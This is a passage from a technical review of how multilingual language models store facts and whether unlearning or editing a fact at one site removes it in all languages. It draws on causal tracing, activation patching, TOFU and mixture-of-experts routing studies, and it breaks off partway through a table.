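# Shared internal representations of facts in multilingual language models, and whether removing a fact at one site removes it in every language

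## How a multilingual model recalls a fact, and what removing it at one site means

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and can answer questions in them. Many such models name Ottawa as the capital of Canada whether asked in English, Dutch or Urdu. Developers sometimes need to remove information from a model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace much of this demand to law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and copyright holders have gone to court over the text that models learn from. Retraining a large model without the disputed text is usually too expensive, so researchers try to remove the information from the finished model. Most of that work uses only English. Whether a removal that succeeds in English also holds in Dutch and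 Urdu depends on how the model stores the fact, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In this research, a "fact" is a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), as in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). The triple is the same in every language, but how much inside the model is also the same is an open question. A shared representation is an internal state, or a set of weights, that the model uses for the same fact in several languages. A language-specific representation is one the model uses for only one language or a few close ones.

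### From the question to "Ottawa"

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, test models on prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their translations; the Dutch one contains "hoofdstad van Canada". The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it splits some languages more finely than others. For their test words, Llama-3.1-70B (an open model from Meta) uses an average of 1.39 tokens per English word and 2.09 per Dutch word. The two prompts therefore do not line up position by position, which makes them harder to compare.

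Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and that vector is the start of a running state at the token's position. The network then works through its layers, often several dozen of them. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer *l* updates the state *h* by addition:

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

Here *a* is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the prompt, and *m* is the contribution of the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Each layer adds these contributions to the state and passes it on.

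Studies of facts in language models focus mostly on the feed-forward network, which has two weight matrices with a row of neurons between them. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming state, using its own weights from the first matrix, and a simple nonlinear function turns that sum into a number, the neuron's activity. The neuron then scales its own vector from the second matrix by this activity and adds the result to the running state. Loosely, each neuron adds particular information when the state matches a particular pattern. Meng and colleagues propose that feed-forward networks in the middle layers respond to a subject such as "Canada" by adding properties of Canada to the state, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position of the prompt. There, an output matrix turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model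 converts these scores into probabilities. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "Ottawa" gets the highest probability for both prompts.

Schut and colleagues describe a common account of multilingual models with three phases. Early layers join tokens into meaningful units, middle layers work on those units (including recalling facts), and late layers pick the output word in the right language. Two studies of factual recall fit this account fairly well. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) tracked how highly the correct answer ranked at each layer, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 15 in BLOOM and layer 12 in LLaMA2, two open models, both versions of the answer rose in rank together. In later layers the English version fell while the other kept rising. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) covered ten languages and found that, in models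 that generate text from left to right, information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the language does. It concludes that languages share the representations of subject and relation, but that the step that extracts the answer is language-specific. So even an account that favours sharing includes a language-specific step at the end, and an attempt to remove a fact could affect either the shared representations or that step.

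### Probes: reading a state and replacing it

The logit lens is the simplest way to inspect a model's intermediate states. It applies the output matrix, normally used only on the final state, to the state at an earlier layer and shows which words that state would make most likely. Schut and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-70B while the model wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, and found "water", "lake" and "sun" in the intermediate layers, before the French words appeared. A model's latent language is the one whose words its intermediate states most resemble. Ottawa is a poor test case for identifying it because the city has the same name in English and Dutch; Vienna, which is "Wenen" in Dutch, would be better. The lens detects only information that aligns with the output vocabulary, so it may miss other information in a state, and a word it shows may play no part in the answer.

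Activation patching tests what an internal state causes by copying it from one run of the model into the matching place in a run on another prompt and checking whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching in states from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language but not the landmark, so it locates where the model holds the language of the prompt. Multilingual research relies heavily on this method. Setting a state to zero instead would damage the language, the landmark and everything else at once.

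*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a small example using prompts in which an actor or a linguist sees a student, and the model must name the actor or linguist again at the end. The experiment replaced states from the actor prompt with states from the linguist prompt. The swap worked at the subject's position in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Meng and colleagues describe the same movement from subject to last token for facts.

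The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting a healthy state into a damaged run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, whereas putting a damaged state into a healthy run tests whether the answer needs the healthy state it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests give different results when a model has two routes to the same output, because the second route still supplies the answer when the first is broken. They also cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70 per cent of what a disabled component had contributed. A set of neurons can therefore hold a fact even if switching it off doesn't change the answer. A patching result also covers only the kind of prompt that produced it, so a result from English prompts can't be assumed to hold for Urdu.

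Causal tracing uses patching to locate a fact. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on one prompt. The clean run gives the right answer. The corrupted run adds random noise to the subject's vectors, which disrupts that answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores a single clean state, and the rise in the probability of the right answer measures that state's effect. In the Canadian example, the noise is added to "Canada", and the states of interest are those that make "Ottawa" more likely again when restored. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older and mainly English model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, which is the main reason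 so many attempts at removal target feed-forward weights in the middle layers.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing", because some authors use it for the version with noise and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. The noise version is also sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly too little, the model recovers the answer without any patch. A trace finds states that are enough to restore an answer, but it doesn't show whether the nearby weights are the best ones to change.

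### Silencing, editing and further training

Three quite different operations go by the name of removing a fact.

Silencing lowers the activity of chosen neurons, often to zero, while the model runs. If it leaves the weights unchanged, it is easy to undo. The neurons chosen can be knowledge neurons, which are feed-forward neurons whose activity is scored as important for producing a given fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, silenced such neurons in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT. They compared the change in probability for the fact in question with the change for a random fact of another type, to check whether the effect was specific to that fact.

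Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, changes the model itself by editing one weight matrix. It treats this matrix, the second feed-forward matrix of a middle layer, as a lookup table in which a pattern representing the subject retrieves the subject's properties. The edit makes "Space Needle" retrieve Paris instead of Seattle while disturbing other entries as little as possible. It replaces the old object with a new one, so it doesn't leave a gap.

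Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. It requires a forget set of items to remove and usually a retain set of items to keep. The crudest version, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to make correct answers in the forget set less likely. This alone tends to severely damage the model, so most versions add a second term that rewards correct answers on the retain set. Others train the model so that "I don't know" becomes more likely than the true answer.

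The boundaries between removal methods are loose. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists methods ranging from full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, to changes in selected weights and methods confined to a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions in the weights or the running state. Localized removal is any attempt to remove a fact by changing only a limited site, whether chosen neurons, one layer, one matrix or one subspace.

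### One site is not one language

"Removing the fact in one place" can refer to the part of the network that changes or to the language of the examples used to change it. These are easy to confuse, but they are independent. Unlearning with only English questions may alter weights in every layer. A ROME edit computed from English prompts changes a single matrix, but the model also uses that matrix for Dutch prompts. If the removal fails in Dutch, the possible explanations depend on the method. With unlearning, the training may not have affected whatever the model uses to recall the fact in Dutch. With ROME, other parts of the network may also support the fact, or the Dutch prompt may produce an activation pattern that the edit does not match.

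*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three languages: the one in which the model learns the facts, the one in which it unlearns them, and the one used for the test questions. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) also separates the language of the question from the language of the answer, and each pairing of the two is a route. A Dutch question with an English answer is one route and a Dutch question with a Dutch answer is another, and a removal can block one but leave the other open. Source languages supply the examples for the removal, and held-out languages appear only in the test. None of these terms identifies the site of the removal.

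### Erased, or only silent

Erasure removes the fact from the weights, while suppression leaves it there but stops the model from stating it. In both cases, "Ottawa" no longer appears in the output. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, warns that the absence of forget-set content from a model's output does not show that the knowledge was deleted. It also describes an intermediate condition in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes a good deal of confusion about legal compliance to treating removal and suppression as interchangeable.

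Ren and colleagues classify methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. They class gradient ascent as removal. They class methods that locate and prune the parameters tied to the forget set as suppression, though pruning may seem more precise. Their survey also discusses evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge in effect suppress it, so testing is needed to determine which has happened.

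The natural test is to compare the model after removal with a retain-only model, one that went through the same training without the forget set. The two should be nearly indistinguishable by some stated measure of distance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that aims at this standard. Most studies use the term more broadly, but the standard is a good one because it avoids treating a score of zero as the target. A model with no information about a novelist can still guess a plausible genre or birthplace, and a plausible guess shares words with the true answer. A model that refuses every question about the novelist scores lower than that, and so behaves differently from a model trained without the data.

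Skow and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. They take the probability of the correct answer in three models: the one that learned the facts (*p*FT), the retain-only model (*p*O, for "oracle") and the model after unlearning (*p*U). Residual access is then

*R* = (*p*U − *p*O) / (*p*FT − *p*O)

With invented values of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.30 in that order, *R* is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, meaning a quarter of the access gained in training remains. An *R* of zero matches real absence of the fact, and a negative value means the removal went too far.

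Nobody has such a comparison for Ottawa. It would require a large model trained on text that omits every sentence, in any language, that states or implies that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Even which sentences to omit is debatable. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

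### TOFU: facts about people who do not exist

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 made-up authors. The language model GPT-4 wrote the pairs from assigned attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning that the experimenter controls. The experimenter trains one copy of a model on all 200 authors, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 per cent). The experimenter also trains a second copy, the retain-only model, on just the remaining authors, which takes only a round of fine-tuning.

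The benchmark also shows that a model can score well above zero on facts it has never learned. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, before it was trained on the fictional authors, and 0.98 afterwards. Maini and colleagues therefore base their main test on how probable each model makes a correct answer relative to several false ones, and check statistically whether the unlearned model differs from the retain-only model. On the 1 per cent split, none of their four unlearning methods produced a model that passed at the usual 0.05 threshold. Yoon and colleagues criticise some later studies for keeping the TOFU questions but dropping the comparison, so that a plain refusal counts as success.

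TOFU is in English, and most of the multilingual studies translate it. Xiang and colleagues use the 1 per cent split in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish; Skow and colleagues use the 10 per cent split in a benchmark of 174 combinations of language and script. The drawback of the control is that a model learns about these authors in a short burst of fine-tuning, often in a single language, whereas Ottawa appears in many languages throughout its original training. After Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in English, but before they removed anything, its answers about the authors in the forget set scored 93 in English and between 10 and 15 in the other four languages. A low score in Turkish after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without the score from before unlearning.

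### Three views, and an example that separates them

One view is that all languages draw on a single shared store, so removing a fact there removes it in every language. Another is that languages, or groups of close languages, have partly separate copies, so a removal can leave some copies working. A third is that the usual removal methods only stop the model from giving the answer and leave the fact stored.

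Two papers use the term "language-independent" in opposite senses. Chen and colleagues apply it to a neuron that belongs to the knowledge neurons of every language they test, and they report that a single edit to such neurons can change a fact in all those languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, apply it to a fact that each language represents separately, with different neurons.

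An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the views. Suppose a model outputs the correct capital of Canada whenever its support for that answer exceeds 1.5. This support is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the language of the question. The shared part may contribute more in some languages than in others.

| Intervention | English | German | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
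| None | 4 + 1 = 5, stated | 3 + 1 = 4, stated | 1 + 2 = 3, stated |
| Remove the shared part | 1, silent | 1, silent | 2, stated |
| Remove Urdu's own part | 5, stated | 4, stated | 1, silent |
| Block the English answer | 5, but silent | 4, stated | 3, stated |

In the table, removing the shared part stops the model from answering in English and German but not in Urdu, so a researcher who tested only English and German would report a complete removal. If recall depended only on the shared store, each language's own part would be close to zero and the model would fail in Urdu too. Removing English's own part, which the table leaves out, would take English from 5 to 4 without visibly changing the answer, even though that part supports it.

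Testing only in English cannot distinguish removing the shared part from blocking the English answer, because the model fails to answer in both cases. A German question can distinguish them, because the model fails to answer it if the shared part was removed but still answers if only English is blocked. But a block might cover all three languages. The model would then fail to answer in any of them even though the support stayed at 5, 4 and 3, and only a method that lifts the block or examines the states behind it would show that nothing had been removed.

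## The view that all languages draw on one shared store

On this view, a model stores the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada once and uses it for every language. This is the strongest version of the three-phase account of early, middle and late layers. The model converts an Urdu question and an English one into the same representation before it retrieves the capital, and languages differ only in how the model converts the question into that representation and produces the answer from it.

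A shared store would explain why models cope with languages that barely appear in their training text. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, note that English made up 89.7 per cent of Llama-2's training text and Chinese only 0.13 per cent. Llama-2 can still translate words into Chinese and fill gaps in Chinese sentences. A model that had to relearn facts from each language's own text would presumably do worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because 0.13 per cent of two trillion tokens is still 2.6 billion tokens, which could state a great many facts. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compare the arrangement to a theory of the human brain in which one region combines information from the separate senses. They expect a model to gain efficiency in a similar way, by bringing together inputs with the same meaning and processing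 them once.

### English words before Chinese ones

Much of the later research builds on Wendler and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2. They gave the model three simple tasks: translating a word into Chinese after four examples, repeating a Chinese word, and filling in the missing word in a Chinese sentence (in English, "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball"). They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This let them use the logit lens to compute the probability of the Chinese and English versions of each answer at every layer.

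In the translation task, the lens on the largest version of the model, which has 80 layers, showed probability spread nearly evenly over the vocabulary up to about layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the correct answer dominated, so a prompt asking for the Chinese for "fleur" produced "flower" in those layers. The Chinese word became dominant only in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared in the smaller versions and in the gap-filling task. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent.

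Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" rather than translating everything into English and back. In their account, this space lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the training text was English. They measured how closely each state aligned with the output vocabulary as a whole, on a scale where a typical output token would score 100 per cent. The states scored about 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to about 30, so most of what a middle-layer state contains has little to do with choosing the next word in any language. Whether the English words contribute anything to the computation is a separate dispute. Wendler and colleagues describe their tasks as toy-like, and none directly tests a subject and a relation.

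Wu and colleagues tested ordinary text instead of word puzzles, and several model families instead of one. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured how similar the final-token states of each pair were at every layer. Because states in a large model can be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning, they subtracted the average similarity of non-matching sentences. Translations were still more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

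The result varies with the mix of languages in a model's training text. Llama-3 is mainly an English model. On Chinese Wikipedia text, its states from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. Baichuan-2 was trained mainly on Chinese, and on English text its intermediate states leaned towards Chinese. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, had no clear latent language. The tokens closest to its middle-layer states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, yet English and Chinese translations still had similar states. A shared representation can therefore exist without resembling English or any other language that the lens can detect.

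Wu and colleagues also checked that later layers use these states. While Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts, they added the difference between its states for "Good" and "Bad" to its running state. This made the continuations more positive, and subtracting the difference made them more negative. English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

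If languages share a concept space, it should be possible to change the concept a model expresses without changing the language, and vice versa. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* with activation patching on Llama 2 7B. One prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and another was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. Copying at any of the first dozen layers had no effect, and the model still output the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it output "limone", the Italian for "lemon", so the copied state determined the language of the answer while the lemon prompt still supplied the meaning. At later layers it output "libro", the Italian for "book".

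That result fits a shared concept, but it also fits a model that represents "book" differently in each language and has a translation step for every language pair. To separate the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from prompts in five input languages and put the average in place of the state for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the Chinese word for "book" went up. If the representations were language-specific, averaging five of them should have produced a mixture that no translation step could use. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages produced no such improvement, so the gain did not come simply from smoothing out noise.

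Including Chinese among the five input languages may have helped a little, but a patch from a German prompt alone also led to the correct Chinese word with high probability. The averaging result also held in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual. Llama 2 7B also wrote dictionary-style definitions from the averaged states that were as good as, or slightly better than, those it wrote from an ordinary prompt.

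This is probably the best evidence that a model can represent meaning separately from language. But it concerns very simple concepts, as Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no ready equivalent in other languages. Evidence of shared concepts also doesn't establish that facts are shared, because a model could have a single representation of Canada for all languages and still recall that its capital is Ottawa through a different mechanism in each.

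### The capital of Canada in two languages

Schut and colleagues ran causal traces on their capital-city prompts in four models: Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27b and Aya-23-35B. In each model, restoring a clean state helped in the middle layers at the name of the country and again in later layers, where they think the model recalls the capital. These two regions fell in similar layers whatever the language of the prompt, which suggests that the model keeps the fact in roughly the same part of the network for all the languages tested. But one layer of a model this size has hundreds of millions of weights, so two languages could depend on the same layer and share few important weights.

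Their next experiment asks whether the internal state for a fact splits into a part for the fact and a part for the language. In their notation, slightly abbreviated:

*h*(capital of Canada) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(English)

*h*(hoofdstad van Canada) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(Dutch)

If both equations hold, a mixture of the two states, with a share α of the Dutch one, has a simple form:

α *h*(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) *h*(capital of Canada) = *h*(Ottawa) + α *h*(Dutch) + (1 − α) *h*(English)

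The Ottawa part stays at full strength whatever the value of α, and only the balance of languages changes. A model that continues from the mixed state should therefore still name the right city. This is more or less what happened. Accuracy on the mixtures was generally between the model's accuracy in one language and its accuracy in the other, with no collapse in the middle. All four models were most likely to answer in English. (Schut and colleagues had to add instructions to the prompts, because the models otherwise tended to describe the city, as in "The capital of Canada is beautiful".)

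The experiment supports the split into two parts but does not establish it, because Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct in either language. If the model had two unrelated states, one leading to the English answer and the other to the Dutch, a mixture of them might produce the answer from the stronger state and still be scored as correct. The averaging experiment on "book" is stricter in this respect because it required the word in one particular language.

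Schut and colleagues don't think the concept space is fully universal. When they steered models towards a topic in open-ended writing, vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. In a neutral space, vectors from every language should work equally well. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, so they were close but still partly language-specific. The lean towards English also varied with training. In Gemma, 71 per cent of the Mandarin words generated had an English equivalent in the intermediate layers, compared with 41 per cent in the more multilingual Aya.

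If there is only one store, it makes little difference for removal whether it is neutral or leans towards English. But they also suggest that a model may have several representations of the same concept and may not use all of them when it writes, which is harder to square with the view of a single store. They suggest this to reconcile their results with those of Wendler and of Dumas.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* supports the view that languages share subjects and relations with experiments that patch states between languages. One experiment put the last-token state from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. At certain layers the model output "Berlin", spelled as in English, so the patched state supplied the relation and the output language, while the Spanish prompt supplied the country. Another experiment put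 the same English state into a Spanish prompt about the official language of France. XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models that generate text from left to right, often output "París", with the Spanish accent. At that stage, the state carried the relation but not yet the output language. A relation from an English prompt could evidently be applied to a subject from a Spanish one, which is hard to explain unless the two languages represent subjects and relations in much the same way. The model also appears to settle the relation before the output language, which fits *Lost in Multilinguality*, where the target language also came last.

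Dumas and colleagues found the opposite order, with the output language settled before the concept. This is probably because the tasks differ. In a translation prompt, the target language is part of the task, much as "capital" is in a question about Canada. The third model in the factual study, mT5, has a separate network for processing the question. In that model, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time, so the patches could not separate them.

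Some results fit this view less well. The feed-forward effect at the subject, which ROME relies on, appeared in EuroLLM and mT5 but was absent from XGLM even in English. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention was the main mechanism for extracting the answer in English, whereas late feed-forward layers played a large part in most other languages. An edit confined to the early or middle layers would not change those late layers. The study also analysed only facts that each model got right, which for XGLM meant 1,812 facts in English and 213 in Ukrainian. It therefore provides little evidence about sharing for the many facts that a model gets wrong.

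### Shared experts in newer models

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The router's choices show which blocks of weights a sentence uses, so sharing between languages is easier to observe than in the dense models that most earlier studies examined. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward weights, and finding out which of them matter takes more work.

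In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) fed translations of the same sentences to Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. For each sentence, they averaged the router's preferences over all the tokens and measured how much each language's average differed from English's. The difference was large in the early layers, small in the middle and large again at the end, as the shared-store view predicts. The main exception was OLMoE, an English-only model, although French and Chinese still followed the pattern in it.

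Routing was most like English for the languages in which a model scored highest on reading comprehension. The correlation between these scores and how much a language's routing differed from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS. For Bambara, a West African language on which the models scored close to chance, routing stayed unlike English throughout.

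Bandarkar and colleagues then identified experts that the models used more for English mathematics than for general English text, and made the router favour those experts in the middle layers when the models were given mathematics problems in other languages. Average scores across ten languages rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5 and from 68.9 to 71.5 in GPT-OSS. Gains on medical questions were a point or less. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers made performance worse. The models seem to do worse in other languages partly because the router doesn't send questions in those languages to experts that could help.

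This evidence comes closest to showing that languages use the same weights. But each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and English and Bengali might use different neurons within the same expert. The interventions also concerned broad skills such as arithmetic, which languages may share more easily than a fact such as the name of a particular city.

### When a model knows a fact in only one language

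The obvious objection is that models often state a fact correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. If a model stored only one copy of the fact, it is hard to see why it would answer correctly in English but not in Japanese. The usual reply is that the model stores the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked in Japanese, perhaps because it doesn't connect the Japanese name of a country with the concept it uses for the English name.

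Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, examined this reply using 12 models, 17 languages and 2,619 facts. They asked each model to recall every fact in every language. They also asked it to translate each fact's subject and object between every pair of languages, and treated a correct translation as a sign that the model connects the names in the two languages. They then compared this "entity alignment" with consistency. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency by taking the facts a model got right in at least one language and calculating the share it got right in both.

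Across language pairs, the correlation between consistency and success at translating subjects was above 0.7 in every model. Where a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also tried supplying the missing connection by adding the subject's English name after the native one, so that a Japanese question about France contained "France" in brackets. This improved recall in all 12 models, with particularly large gains for languages in non-Latin scripts. In OLMo 13B, a mainly English model, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.56. The English name doesn't contain the answer, so in many of these failures the model must have stored the fact but been unable to access it. The table gives the results for four of the models.

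| Model | Subject or object translates | Correct in both languages | Consistency | Consistency with English name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 94% | 35% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 12B | over 99% | 64% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 8B | over 99% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| OLMo 13B | 88% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The table also shows that the reply leaves much of the inconsistency unexplained. By this measure, Gemma 12B connects the names in nearly every case, yet it answers correctly in both languages only 64 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy of 0.73 implies that it answers correctly in only one language in about 18 per cent of cases. Adding the English name closes less than a third of the gap to perfect consistency in each of the four models.

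Defenders of a single store can partly answer this evidence. The measure of alignment is lenient, since it requires only one successful translation out of four. A question may also reach the store, but the model may then fail to put the object into words. Liu and colleagues suggest that consistent recall also requires the model to represent the relation and retrieve the fact, in addition to matching names. That explanation is harder to reconcile with a single store, because if the Japanese and English questions both arrive there in the same form, retrieval should succeed for both or fail for both. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that when a model recalls a fact in both languages without any alignment, which is rare, it may have memorised the fact separately in each.

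### What one removal should do

If all languages draw on one shared store, removing a fact once, in the layers they share, should remove it from every language. The language of the examples used for the removal shouldn't matter, as long as the change reaches the store. Changing only the late layers might stop the model from stating the fact in one language but not in the others. The entity-alignment results suggest a further check. After a successful removal, adding the country's English name to a Japanese question should not help the model give the capital, because the fact would no longer be in the store.

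The weak point in this prediction is the assumption that similar states come from common weights. Different weights in earlier layers can produce similar states. When a state from a German prompt works after being patched into a French one, the result shows that later layers can use the state, but not which weights produced it. The mixing and averaging experiments have the same limitation.

Supporters can reply that a network is deterministic, so if the English and Urdu questions produced exactly the same state before the layer that retrieves the capital, the same neurons would respond to both. Removing the fact from those neurons would then remove it in both languages. But the states in these studies are only similar. Each retains some trace of its language, which may be enough to change which neurons respond.

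A small invented example shows how. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, which represent Canada, English and Urdu. The English question gives (3, 1, 0) and the Urdu question gives (3, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9. One neuron computes Canada + 4 × English − 5 and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is 2 for the English question and 0 for the Urdu one. A second neuron uses Urdu in place of English, so it responds only to the Urdu question. Each neuron adds its output to a fourth number in the state, which represents Ottawa. Both states therefore gain 2 for Ottawa, and their similarity rises to about 0.93. A researcher comparing them would see two languages converging on one answer in one layer. Deleting the first neuron would remove Ottawa from the English answer but leave the Urdu answer unchanged.

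## The view that languages hold partly separate copies

In that example, the two neurons are in effect two copies of one fact. If real models contain many such copies, a model trained on text about Canada's capital in English, German and Urdu may have stored the fact three times, or once for English and German and again for Urdu. Changing one copy would then leave the others working. The languages could still share their concept of Canada.

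### Which neurons respond to a fact

Zhao and colleagues made an early case for separate copies. They studied m-BERT, a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages, which fills gaps in sentences instead of continuing a text. They tested it on 37,498 facts, each written as a sentence with a gap. The model is weak by current standards. It filled 19 per cent of the gaps correctly in English and under 1 per cent in Thai. To compare neurons, they used only facts that the model got right, in the 30 languages where it did best.

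One test sentence was "William Pitt the Younger used to work in ___". For each fact, the researchers recorded the neurons' values at the gap and compared them with the average over other facts with the same relation. They counted a neuron as active if its value was far from that average, which filtered out activity that any sentence about a workplace would cause. The English and German versions of the sentence activated similar neurons, as did the Indonesian and Malay versions, but the two pairs had different patterns. By this measure, m-BERT represented the fact twice, once for each pair of languages.

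They then took the 50 most active neurons for a fact in each language, and divided the number that two languages shared by the number of distinct neurons on the two lists. The average was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons out of 50. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap, since m-BERT has thousands of neurons, but about 31 neurons on each list were still missing from the other. English and Chinese scored 0.21, although they overlapped more on certain facts, often ones with a common token such as "Google". The model tended to predict the same facts correctly in neighbouring languages, but did not reliably use the same neurons for them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sharing depends largely on the particular fact.

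The researchers observed these neurons without changing them, so the overlap does not show which neurons the model needs to produce the answer. The gap also appears where the model prepares its answer, so some of the difference between languages may come from how the answer is worded.

To find out how m-BERT had learned each fact, the researchers searched each language's late-2018 Wikipedia for passages containing both the subject and the object. If the model answered correctly in Albanian but the Albanian Wikipedia had no such passage, it had either transferred the fact from another language or guessed. Many of these answers were easy to guess because they repeated part of the subject, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega", or followed from a name, as in "The native language of Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean". Transfer is the more likely explanation for the remaining facts, such as the network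 on which the series *Crime & Punishment* first aired (NBC).

This gave three types of fact: facts for which languages use separate neurons, facts for which they share neurons but which the model learned from each language's own text, and facts transferred from one language to another. Zhao and colleagues judged that only a fraction of the correct answers for which they found no source came from transfer. Even that fraction may be too high, because their search probably missed some passages. Their examples of facts missing from the Afrikaans Wikipedia include London being the capital of the United Kingdom.

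### Where a Persian answer comes from

Finding a fact in a language's Wikipedia shows that a model could have learned it in that language, but not that it did. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by changing the training text. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English to preserve what it had already learned. They chose 500 facts across 20 relations. Of these, 386 were about subjects known around the world, such as Albert Einstein, and 114 were about subjects from the Persian-speaking world.

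They trained several versions of the model on different selections of the Persian text. The strictest selection left out every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of the 500 facts, which cut the text by 8.5 per cent. A control selection left out nearly as much text but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object. In the test, each model chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, such as the capitals of neighbouring countries. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and the original English model scored 26.0 per cent in Persian.

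| Persian text in training | Persian accuracy, all facts | Persian accuracy, facts the model knew in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All of it | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| All but random sentences (control) | 47.2% | 61.6% |
| No sentences with both subject and object | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those with the subject | 28.0% | 35.6% |

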